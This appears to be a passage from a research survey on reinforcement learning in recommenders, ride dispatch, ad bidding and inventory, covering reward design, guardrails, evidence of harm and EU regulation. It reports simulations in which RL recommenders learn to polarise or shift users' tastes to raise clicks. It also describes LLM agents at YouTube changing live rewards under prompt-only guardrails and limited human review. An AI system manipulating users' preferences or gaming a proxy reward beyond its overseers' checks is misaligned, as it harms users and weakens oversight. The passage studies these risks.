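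Google has looked for early signs of long-term satisfaction. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a study of logs from a platform with billions of users, compared people who initially visited equally often and identified behaviour patterns that predicted more frequent visits five months later. The researchers then added those patterns to an RL recommender's reward. Matching people by how often they visited removes one source of error, but the patterns may still predict later visits without causing them. For example, curious people might both watch a wider variety of videos and come back more often, in which case showing everyone more variety won't necessarily make them visit more.

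### Why offline gains vanish

A more powerful model can also make results worse if it is trained on the wrong objective. In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues report that some of Netflix's neural networks did much better than older methods on historical data, but showed no gain in A/B tests or, in rare cases, a loss. They explain that a powerful model given the wrong problem "will solve it more accurately than less powerful models would". A crude model may not be able to exploit the gap between plays and satisfaction, so the gap stays hidden until a more powerful model replaces the crude one.

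Historical data create further problems. As with Facebook's click predictions for notifications, a model gets full credit for predicting a play that would have happened without the recommendation. The data also consist mostly of reactions to what the old system displayed prominently. Netflix responded by revising its metrics along with its models, randomizing some recommendations and recording their probabilities, and training on titles that members had found through search, since those plays depend less on what the recommender showed them.

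Pan and colleagues still regard such an offline gain as real. They suggest keeping the stronger model and adjusting the proxy reward until the online results improve too. This makes sense if the reward was the weak part, but each adjustment is another attempt to pass the same A/B test.

Netflix's newest published ranker has a more elaborate reward. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranker, which is built on a large language model that reads a member's history as text. Separate reward models score each past engagement, and the score determines how much that engagement counts in training. Some of these models estimate whether an engagement makes members return or explore more of the catalogue. Others shift the balance between films, games, live events and podcasts, or between new and old titles, to meet business objectives. The combined weight therefore reflects both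 members' satisfaction and what Netflix wants them to watch, in proportions the company has not published.

This is weighted supervised training, not full RL. Li and colleagues found additional gains from an RL method in early experiments but judged it too expensive to train. In a four-week test on about a tenth of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the core online metric by 0.006%, a statistically significant gain at that scale. Offline, it improved by 1.6% on a measure of how high it ranked the titles members went on to choose. The two percentages use different scales, so their ratio does not show how much of the gain was lost, but a reader could not estimate the online gain from the offline figure alone.

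### Holding a secondary metric above a floor

Companies usually protect guardrail metrics by rejecting a change that harms them in an A/B test. YouTube also adjusts its ranking automatically to keep these metrics from falling.

The simple approach gives each secondary objective a fixed weight in the score. Wu and colleagues found that such weights soon became outdated. One change to a model's architecture, unrelated to the secondary objective, shifted that objective by 13.15%. After they replaced the fixed weight with one that the system recalculates to satisfy a constraint, the same change shifted it by 1.46%.

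Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, turn this into a general procedure, Automated Constraint Targeting. It solves

$$\min_W \lVert W \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_i(W) \ge \varepsilon_i \ \text{ for each secondary metric } i$$

where *W* is the list of weights, *S* the level of a metric under those weights and ε its floor. The smallest weights that reach every floor disturb the original ranking least.

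To predict *S* without a live test for every weight, YouTube shows randomly chosen pairs of candidate videos in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. The software then replays the pairs under each set of weights, counts the video with the higher score as the winner, and averages the metric over the winners. Suppose the metric is likes and its floor is 4.5%. The winners have likes in 4.0% of cases with a weight of 0, 4.3% with 0.1, 4.6% with 0.2 and 4.9% with 0.3. ACT picks 0.2, the lowest of these weights that meets the floor. If the ranking had already met the floor, ACT would have left the weight at 0.

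The procedure runs regularly, for example daily, and separately for each experimental version of the ranking, so engineers can compare versions that all meet the same floors. Otherwise, a new model might score higher on the main metric only by scoring lower on a secondary one.

Chang and colleagues tested ACT on a model that they had deliberately altered to depress one metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT. The smaller drop is still almost three times the 0.8% by which a routine retraining moves the metric. (A second metric drifted by 0.39% with a fixed weight and by 0.03% with ACT. The paper gives both figures as increases, although it describes that variant too as a decrease.) It is unsurprising that some drop remained, because the floor applies to a forecast. Across 100 past experiments, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.82 with the live changes,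 which means they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation.

Such a floor also holds only on average. An overall rate of 4.6% could be 5% for nine-tenths of users and 1% for the rest. The floor also protects only what someone chose to measure. Chang and colleagues list responsibility among the objectives that recommenders balance, but they describe their two test metrics only as "a video property" and one that governs the ranking of different formats. Outsiders can't tell whether any of YouTube's floors concerns harm to users.

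### Agents that write the reward

Until recently, people wrote all of these rewards. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes software at YouTube in which language-model agents propose changes to the ranking model and test them on live users. The agents, which run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, may change the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network during training), the network's architecture and the definition of the reward. A typical proposal edits about ten lines of a model definition that is about a thousand lines long.

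The first test of an optimizer or architecture is the training loss, which measures prediction error. The loss can't be used to judge a new reward, because it measures error relative to that reward. A model that predicts only clicks has an easier task than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, so it will have a lower loss without being any better for viewers. The agent that works on rewards therefore queries the user logs for patterns, such as a correlation between shares and watch time. It writes a reward based on what it finds, trains a model on it, and checks how well the model's predictions agree with a behaviour that engineers consider desirable. The paper's example is watching a video for longer than a set duration.

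| Stage | Test or decision | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Research idea | What to work on | Engineers |
| Proposal | Training loss, or agreement with desirable behaviour | Offline agent |
| Choice of live experiments | Ranking of candidates by past results | Online agent |
| Live experiment | Business metrics on real users | Online agent |
| Review | The metrics collected | Engineers |

People are involved at the beginning and the end of the process. The online agent decides which candidates get live traffic and which experiments to stop. Wang and colleagues don't describe anyone approving a reward before it is used on viewers, or how engineers decide on a launch after seeing the metrics.

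The guardrails at this stage are instructions in the online agent's prompt, for instance that a certain metric must not rise by more than 1%. The language model is supposed to take these limits into account when it ranks the candidates. The paper describes no separate program that checks whether it does, whereas in BCOOLER a program removed every action whose forecast broke a limit. YouTube may well have such checks, and ACT could supply some of them, but the paper's account of the agents doesn't mention ACT.

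One of the rewards the agents found went into production. The old reward had the form (A + B) × C, and the agent multiplied it by a new factor that indicates whether the person is actively engaging with the site. In the code fragment shown in the paper, the factor shrinks the reward as some logged quantity grows, but never below a minimum. Wang and colleagues don't disclose the quantity, but if it were minutes without any input, for instance, the factor would reduce the reward for a video playing in an empty room.

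This reward raised YouTube's main site-wide metric by 0.05% and the page's own metric by 0.17%. In another project, engineers had tried for months without improving both metrics. Within two weeks, the agents raised them by 0.05% and 0.21% by tuning four numbers in an existing reward, using only live experiments. On average, the agents' launches did better than 64% of the launches people had made in the previous six months on the site-wide metric, and 73% on the page's metric. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

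Those are substantial results for such a mature product, but running many experiments makes it more likely that some gains are due to luck. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers. If 100 changes with no effect were each tested live at the usual 95% confidence level, two or three would show a significant gain by luck. The page-level gains from the two reward changes are probably too clear to be luck. The site-wide gain from the tuning is less certain, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.08%, and Wang and colleagues report no repeat test on fresh users.

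*RecHarness* (2026) lists similar systems from other teams and identifies a different weakness, which is that language models waste many costly trials when they are free to choose what to explore. YouTube's agents at first explored too cautiously. Unless they were explicitly told to innovate, they proposed a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11.

A final review of metrics will catch a reward that lowers them, but it is much less likely to catch one that raises them in an undesirable way, because the engineers see the same numbers that the agents were trying to increase. The proposed code provides a different kind of evidence. An engineer could read the proposals that change the reward before they affect any viewer, and ask what else would increase the new factor. Even 100 proposals a week, at ten lines each, come to 1,000 lines, and only some of the proposals change the reward.

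## What harm have recommender systems done, and can it be traced to reinforcement learning?

The rewards that YouTube, Meta and Netflix describe come from recorded behaviour, so they can rise while viewers get angrier or come to want different things. Critics of recommender systems make three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that ranking by engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, promotes content that people say they don't want. The second is that recommendations change people's tastes and opinions. The third is that a system trained to raise long-run reward has an incentive to cause such changes. Only the third claim is specific to reinforcement learning.

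### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of the same people's Twitter feeds. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 users. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Some of the anger in any feed reflects whom the person chose to follow, and the comparison shows what the ranking added. The participants rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

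| Rating | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

The claim that the ranking shows people content they don't want therefore holds for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole, which people slightly preferred. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political tweets they saw.

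Ranking by what people say they want also has a side effect, because it can reduce what they see from the other political side. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets, about 20 in all, by whether the person wanted more like them. Anger and partisanship in the tweets fell, but mainly because fewer came from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. There may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote, since the ranking had only 20 tweets to choose from and half of them had been picked for engagement.

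The audit covers one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. It also can't show whether their bad feelings about political opponents lasted beyond the survey.

### Did changing the feed change people's opinions?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this null result. In the summer of 2023, they paid US users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

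Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the ranking on moved views about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who already had the ranked feed, turning it off changed none of these views. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranking led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns ranking off can therefore miss an effect that has already happened. However, only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may respond to ranking differently from everyone else. Neither switch affected hostility between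 the parties or people's satisfaction with their lives.

Other researchers kept algorithmic ranking but changed what it promoted. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-sort the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes rated that party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did. Those who saw more such posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Reposts, likes and time on the site did not change significantly, so a platform might be able to demote these posts without losing much engagement.

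Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test of the same kind. They tried five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible outlets. Averaged over all five, the rankings lowered an index of polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by similar amounts on Facebook and Reddit. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so the effects might have been larger if it had covered phones as well. Polarization was one of ten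 planned outcomes. If the rankings had affected none of the ten, there would still have been roughly a 40% chance of at least one significant result by luck. Three were significant, so luck is less likely to explain all of them.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more, either evenly balanced or mostly from the same side as the last one. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their opinions. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos also had little effect. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the results are evidence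 against the idea that YouTube radicalizes most people in an evening, but they provide little evidence about the effects of years of viewing or about unusually susceptible people.

These experiments support the modest claim that some feeds shift some political opinions and feelings, usually by a small amount on average. A small average could still include large effects on a few people. Feeds may also have effects that surveys of individuals would miss. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed makes a political debate less segregated even if nobody's attitudes change, because people spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. A review, *Consensus or conflict?*, concludes that the evidence is more consistent with a narrowing of what people see than with sealed "filter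 bubbles".

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Recommenders can also have lasting effects through feedback loops, because each new version learns from people's reactions to what earlier versions showed them. If a system rarely shows someone a type of video, it collects few clicks on that type and so has little evidence for showing it more often.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform that aimed to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

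According to the researchers, many viewers already liked celebrity videos and the system had been showing them too few. The campaign produced enough clicks to reveal this, and later versions of the system recommended more celebrity videos. A system that updates on clicks could do this without planning ahead. But the logs would look much the same if the campaign had created the taste, since in both cases people click more after they see more. To tell the two apart, researchers need a measure of what people want that does not depend on what the system showed them.

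*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a known pattern in which recommendations lead each person to explore more while concentrating overall demand on fewer items, so feedback loops don't always narrow what an individual sees.

### How a longer horizon can reward changing a taste

A hypothetical two-day example shows where the incentive comes from. A recommender shows a user one item today and one tomorrow, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The user clicks on nature films 50% of the time and on angry political clips 40% of the time. Watching a nature film doesn't change these tastes. Seeing a political clip draws the user into the dispute and raises the chance of a click on another political clip tomorrow to 80%.

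| Shown today | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow, with the best choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature film | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Political clip | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system trained on immediate clicks shows the nature film today, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, and shows another tomorrow. A system trained on the total shows the political clip, giving up 0.1 clicks today to gain 0.3 tomorrow. If tomorrow's clicks count for a fraction γ of today's, the political clip wins when

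$$0.4 + 0.8\gamma > 0.5 + 0.5\gamma, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The system can learn to make the user angrier without being told to, because the reward counts clicks regardless of which taste they come from and doesn't penalize changing that taste. The incentive would be the same if the second item were a jazz concert and the user came to love jazz. It therefore isn't always harmful, but the reward doesn't distinguish good changes in taste from harmful ones.

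A short-sighted system can cause the same shift. If the user already clicked on political clips 55% of the time, the system would show one to get today's click, and the user's taste would change as a side effect. Blaming a long horizon therefore requires evidence that the system gave up reward now for more later, not just that people's tastes shifted.

The later reward also has to arrive soon enough to count. The YouTube policy that Chen and colleagues described added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a recommendation could raise the total by changing someone's mood for the evening, but not by changing their taste in a way that produced rewards only after several months.

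### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard RL algorithm would find such a strategy. Their recommender made 30 suggestions to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more loyal to their own, as some studies of real social media users have found.

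The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 10% on the others. If the user's taste didn't change, showing 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that showing eight right-wing articles first raises the chance of a click on a left-wing article to 75%, the maximum in the simulation. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks on average and the 22 left-wing articles that followed would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The trained policy did something similar. It spent roughly the first quarter of the run identifying the user's leaning, the second quarter showing mostly opposing articles, and the rest showing articles from the user's own side. It mostly recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whose taste it couldn't usefully change.

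The training used only five kinds of user, and the researchers built the polarizing effect into all of them except the centrist. A simple alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as much reward. A high reward therefore did not require polarizing users on purpose, but repeated training runs still produced that strategy.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared RL with a short-sighted policy on the same simulated users. These users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see. Some tastes also made users' choices more predictable, which made the users easier to engage. The table shows how engaging the chosen items were under the tastes users developed, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed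 with random recommendations. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Developed tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

RL achieved the most engagement, but with items that would not have interested the same users before their tastes changed. The short-sighted policy moved tastes in the same direction, but less far. The penalized policy avoided most of the shift, which is partly expected because its reward included the last two columns. Its engagement was 30% lower than RL's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that considers a 0.05% gain a success would probably disagree.

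Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which RL would act on its incentive. Both simulations show that the incentive can affect what an RL system learns, but not how often this happens on a real platform.

### Can anyone trace the harm to reinforcement learning?

Most of the field evidence comes from systems that outsiders cannot classify, or that look like supervised prediction, in which a model learns from past examples to forecast people's reactions. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 was based on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replies and retweets. They also cite a 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted viewing time, likes and comments. Ranking by such predictions can promote angry posts without estimating how showing a post today affects clicks next week.

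Methods simpler than RL can have similar effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which popularity-based rankings polarized the audience more when they rewarded engagement and personalized the results. So removing RL from a recommender would not necessarily remove the harm.

The published tests of YouTube's RL systems, by contrast, identify the training method but report engagement or satisfaction metrics, not people's opinions or tastes before and after. No published field experiment shows that long-horizon training changed people more than short-horizon training would have. This doesn't show that long-horizon training is safe, because none of the experiments described here varied the horizon.

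An experiment that did so would have to run inside a platform, since a browser extension can re-sort posts but can't retrain the platform's model. The platform would train two rankers with the same reward, inputs, network, candidate videos and amount of random exploration, and vary only the weight on later rewards. One ranker would have γ = 0 and the other a γ close to 1, with a horizon of weeks. A third group of users would get a chronological feed, so that each ranker could be compared with no personalization.

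In an experiment comparing two rankers, each should train only on data from its own group of users. If both trained on pooled data, each would also learn from tastes that the other had changed, which could hide a difference between the rankers. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that an ordinary A/B test, in which most people stay on the old system, mismeasures the effect of a full launch.

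The groups would have to stay separate for months, which Twitter has shown is feasible. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a long-running control group of nearly two million daily active accounts with chronological, unpersonalized feeds.

The two groups would see different videos, so clicks alone would not measure the outcome. Before and after the trial, the researchers could show everyone the same random selection of videos and ask about their opinions, their well-being and whether they were happy with any changes. To detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations four times out of five, a simple comparison would need about 17,000 survey respondents in each group, although baseline surveys could reduce that number. A large platform could recruit them easily, but the total is almost four times the sample in Stray and colleagues' study.

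A difference in tastes would show that the horizon mattered but not why, since planning ahead also changes recommendations for harmless reasons, such as starting a user on a long series. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a stricter test, under which a system exploits its influence if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later tastes. A platform can't remove that effect in real people, but it could fit a simulator to its logs, as Carroll and colleagues propose, train one policy with changing tastes and another with fixed ones, and compare their recommendations. The answer would depend on how well the simulator captures real changes in taste.

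### European duties on risk, audits and feeds

Regulators can act without settling whether reinforcement learning caused the harm. The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however they train their recommenders. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks from their design and algorithms at least once a year, including risks to minors and to mental health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Under Article 37, they must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like.

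A chronological feed of followed accounts is one way to satisfy Article 38. If the results from X apply elsewhere, this option protects people who choose it early better than people who switch to it later, because those who switch will still see posts from accounts they followed while using the ranked feed.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has concentrated on TikTok and Meta. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback and a highly personalized recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of the global turnover of its owner, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in $186 billion for 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically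 false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means.

Meta received similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July 2026. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion. The findings also cover notifications and personalized recommendation algorithms, according to *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (MediaPost, 2026). Meta could turn off infinite scroll without changing what its ranking rewards, so the recommendation algorithms need a separate remedy.

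The finding closest to the research on feedback loops came on 6 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* objects that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission considers both TikTok's risk assessment and its countermeasures inadequate. The recommendation pattern could come from supervised ranking or RL. To meet the objection, TikTok would have to show what happens over a sequence of recommendations, which a test of one video at a time can't do.

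Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision. These findings were the fifth set against TikTok. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), a commentary by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, noted the same day that TikTok had not yet faced far-reaching consequences and argued that the Commission could already intervene.

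### The Los Angeles verdict

US courts have considered these harms in lawsuits for damages. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, responsible for damage to a young woman's mental health. She says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict.

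Meta appealed in July 2026, challenging the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later, also in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The verdict concerns one person and the design of whole products, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any single part. A jury can hold a company responsible for a product without deciding how much of the harm came from the ranking, the notifications or the endless scroll. The plaintiff also did not have to show that a system trained to maximize long-term reward had changed what she wanted.

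## How are learned systems for dispatch, bidding, pricing and stock control kept within limits?

In markets such as ride dispatch and advertising, a learned system affects people whose interests are missing from its reward, because a driver sent to one passenger can't collect another and an advertiser who wins a space keeps a rival out of it. This also makes the system harder to test than a video recommender, which can show one person a video without taking it away from anyone else. Companies have mostly kept control by letting the learned part set one quantity inside an older rule or program, which still makes the final decision.

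### One term in DiDi's matching score

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, pairs waiting passengers with free drivers every two seconds. A conventional matching algorithm picks the set of pairs with the highest total score. In the version that Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, tested in DiDi's international markets, each pair's score is

$$\text{score} = p\,\big[\,w_1 \cdot \text{fare} + w_2 \cdot (\gamma V_{\text{destination}} - V_{\text{now}}) - w_3 \cdot \text{penalty}\,\big]$$

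Here *p* is the chance that the trip goes ahead, and the penalty covers business concerns such as a long drive to the pickup. RL, with the fare as its reward, supplies only *V*, the future fares a driver can expect from a given place.

Suppose a driver is somewhere worth $20 in future fares. A $12 trip ends in a suburb worth $15, and a $10 trip ends at a station worth $25. If the fare and the change in future fares are weighted equally, with no discounting, the suburb trip scores 12 − 5 = 7 and the station trip scores 10 + 5 = 15, so the driver goes to the station.

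Whatever the value of *V*, the matching algorithm gives each driver at most one passenger, and either of them can still cancel. The software also rescales the fare, location and penalty terms to between 0 and 1, so that one extreme estimate can't determine the score. But the learned location term can still outweigh the fare. When the researchers tuned the weights for one city in a simulator, the location term's share of the combined fare and location weight rose from 57% at the start of the day to 99% at the end.

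The live test alternated between the learned matcher and a short-sighted one every three hours for two weeks in five cities. Total driver income rose by 1.3% on average, with results ranging from a 2.0% gain to a 0.7% loss. In the two smallest cities, the share of requests that became completed trips fell by 0.8% and 1.1%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so those losses could be noise.

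"Driver income" here is proportional to the value of completed trips. It leaves out fuel and unpaid waiting, and doesn't show how it is divided among drivers. If 60 of 100 equally paid drivers gained 5% and the other 40 lost 4%, the total would rise by 1.4%. The score also gives lower priority to passengers going to quiet districts, who may wait longer when drivers are scarce. The published results don't break down income by driver or service by destination.

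### Alibaba's bidding rule

Advertisers on Alibaba's shopping sites can let the platform's software bid for them. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, use a linear rule from earlier auction research:

$$\text{bid} = \alpha \times \text{predicted chance of a purchase}$$

Every hour, the policy chooses α from 100 levels, based on the remaining budget and recent figures such as clicks and costs. The reward is the value of the purchases made in that hour.

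Setting each bid to α times the predicted chance of a purchase limits the damage when the policy chooses a bad α. Suppose α is 50 and two searches have predicted purchase chances of 2% and 0.4%, so the bids are 1.00 and 0.20. If the policy wrongly doubles α, the bids become 2.00 and 0.40. The advertiser overpays but still bids five times as much for the better prospect, and the policy can correct α an hour later. A network that set each bid directly could bid 2.00 for the worse prospect. The rule does not protect against bad purchase predictions, which would put the bids in the wrong proportions whatever the value of α.

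*Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds a limit on how fast the policy can change its bids. Each bid is the ad space's value divided by a number λ, which the policy can change by at most 8% every 15 minutes. Even if the policy cut λ by the full 8% each time, doubling the bids would take more than two hours.

The budget is the firmest limit on a bidding system. Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* that Alibaba's platform stops bidding automatically when an advertiser's money runs out, so the software cannot overspend. But it can still spend the budget badly. When Wu and colleagues first rewarded their agent for the value it won in each 15-minute step, it learned to buy heavily early in the day and ran out of money, winning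 only 42% of the best possible value in a replay of past auctions.

Wu and colleagues then credited each choice with the best full-day total that had ever followed it. Suppose aggressive bidding at dawn wins 10 clicks immediately and 60 over the day, while patient bidding wins 4 immediately and 100 over the day. The old reward credits these choices with 10 and 4, and the new reward credits them with 60 and 100. With the new reward, the agent won 89% of the best possible value. They prove, for a simplified setting without chance, that a policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the old one. The original objective was therefore sound, and the problem was how the agent learned from the old reward.

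### Experiments with advertisers' money

A bidding system can't learn much unless it sometimes makes bids that the current policy wouldn't, and advertisers pay for those experiments. According to Rawat, Meta keeps partly trained bidding policies off live traffic because even slightly poor ones can lose millions of dollars within hours. To collect training data, Meta added small random changes to its existing bids for two weeks, which reduced performance by about half a percent.

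Alibaba's simulator was a poor substitute for live experiments. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, compared ten policies in the simulator and in real auctions. The policy ranked first in the simulator came ninth in the live tests, at −2.5%, and the one ranked seventh came first, at +4.4%. The rank correlation across all ten was about −0.5, so policies that ranked higher in the simulator tended to do worse in the live tests. The simulator left out the first stage of the real auction and kept market prices fixed, while real rivals change their bids.

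Their solution was to experiment live, but only in a narrow band around the existing policy's bids. If moving a bid by one unit can reduce the day's total value by at most *L*, and the experiment lasts *n* steps, then (ignoring discounting) the bid may move by

$$\xi = \frac{\text{acceptable loss}}{L \times n}$$

The researchers set the acceptable loss at 5%. In a live test on 1,300 advertisers, experimenting reduced the value won by 1.8%. That figure is for all the advertisers combined, so some may have lost more than 5%. The guarantee also depends on *L*, which they derive from assumptions about how the auction behaves.

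### A target level for stock

Alibaba also uses RL to order goods for its Tmall marketplace. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) train the policy to reduce both the share of days on which a product is sold out and the number of days that stock sits unsold. In their published test, a policy could let products sell out on one more day in every hundred and still score better if it shortened storage by more than about two days. The sellout measure doesn't account for how many customers are unable to buy the product on a given day.

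The policy sets a target, and a formula turns it into an order:

$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{stock on hand or on its way},\; 0)$$

The system orders enough to bring its stock, including units on the way, up to a target. With a target of 500 units, 320 in the warehouse and 100 on the way, it orders 80. This base-stock rule is much older than deep RL, and it makes orders easier to explain and sensible ones easier to learn. It rules out negative orders but prohibits very little else. Xie and colleagues point out that the network can in principle learn to undo the rule, because the target can itself depend on the current stock. Their model assumes that order sizes are bounded, but they give no figure for the largest order and mention no human approval. Managers steer the system by setting goals for service and turnover, which the software converts into reward weights.

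In the July 2024 pilot, storage time fell by 9.5 days and the sell-out rate by 0.83 points, relative to products outside the pilot. But Alibaba had chosen the pilot products because they had stock problems. Such products tend to improve anyway, and comparing changes between the two groups doesn't remove that effect. By April 2025, the policy was running all international products and 87% of domestic ones, so the researchers had to compare it with a simulation of the old system. In that comparison, storage time fell by only one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no clear change in sell-outs. The company values the reduction in stock at 350 million yuan, which saves about 13 million yuan a year in financing costs.

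Neither measure covers the effect on suppliers. A retailer can hold less stock by ordering less regularly, which leaves suppliers with more uncertainty, and Xie and colleagues report no measure of this. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) reports a live trial that cut a large company's stock by about 12% without a significant change in revenue. Orders can change a lot when stock is cut. In a trial at a large online retailer, described in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), stock fell by 15.2% while the quantity ordered rose by 31.1%. Whether such a change helped or hurt suppliers would depend on how much of each order they could deliver and how much notice they had.

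### When the control group shares drivers or budgets

An ordinary A/B test assumes that treating one group doesn't affect the other. Suppose 100 people request rides and 80 drivers are free. A new system gives priority to 50 of the passengers. All 50 get rides, leaving 30 drivers for the other 50. The test shows completion rates of 100% and 60%, which looks like a large improvement, but if the company gives everyone the new system, 80 people will still get rides, as before. Economists call this problem interference.

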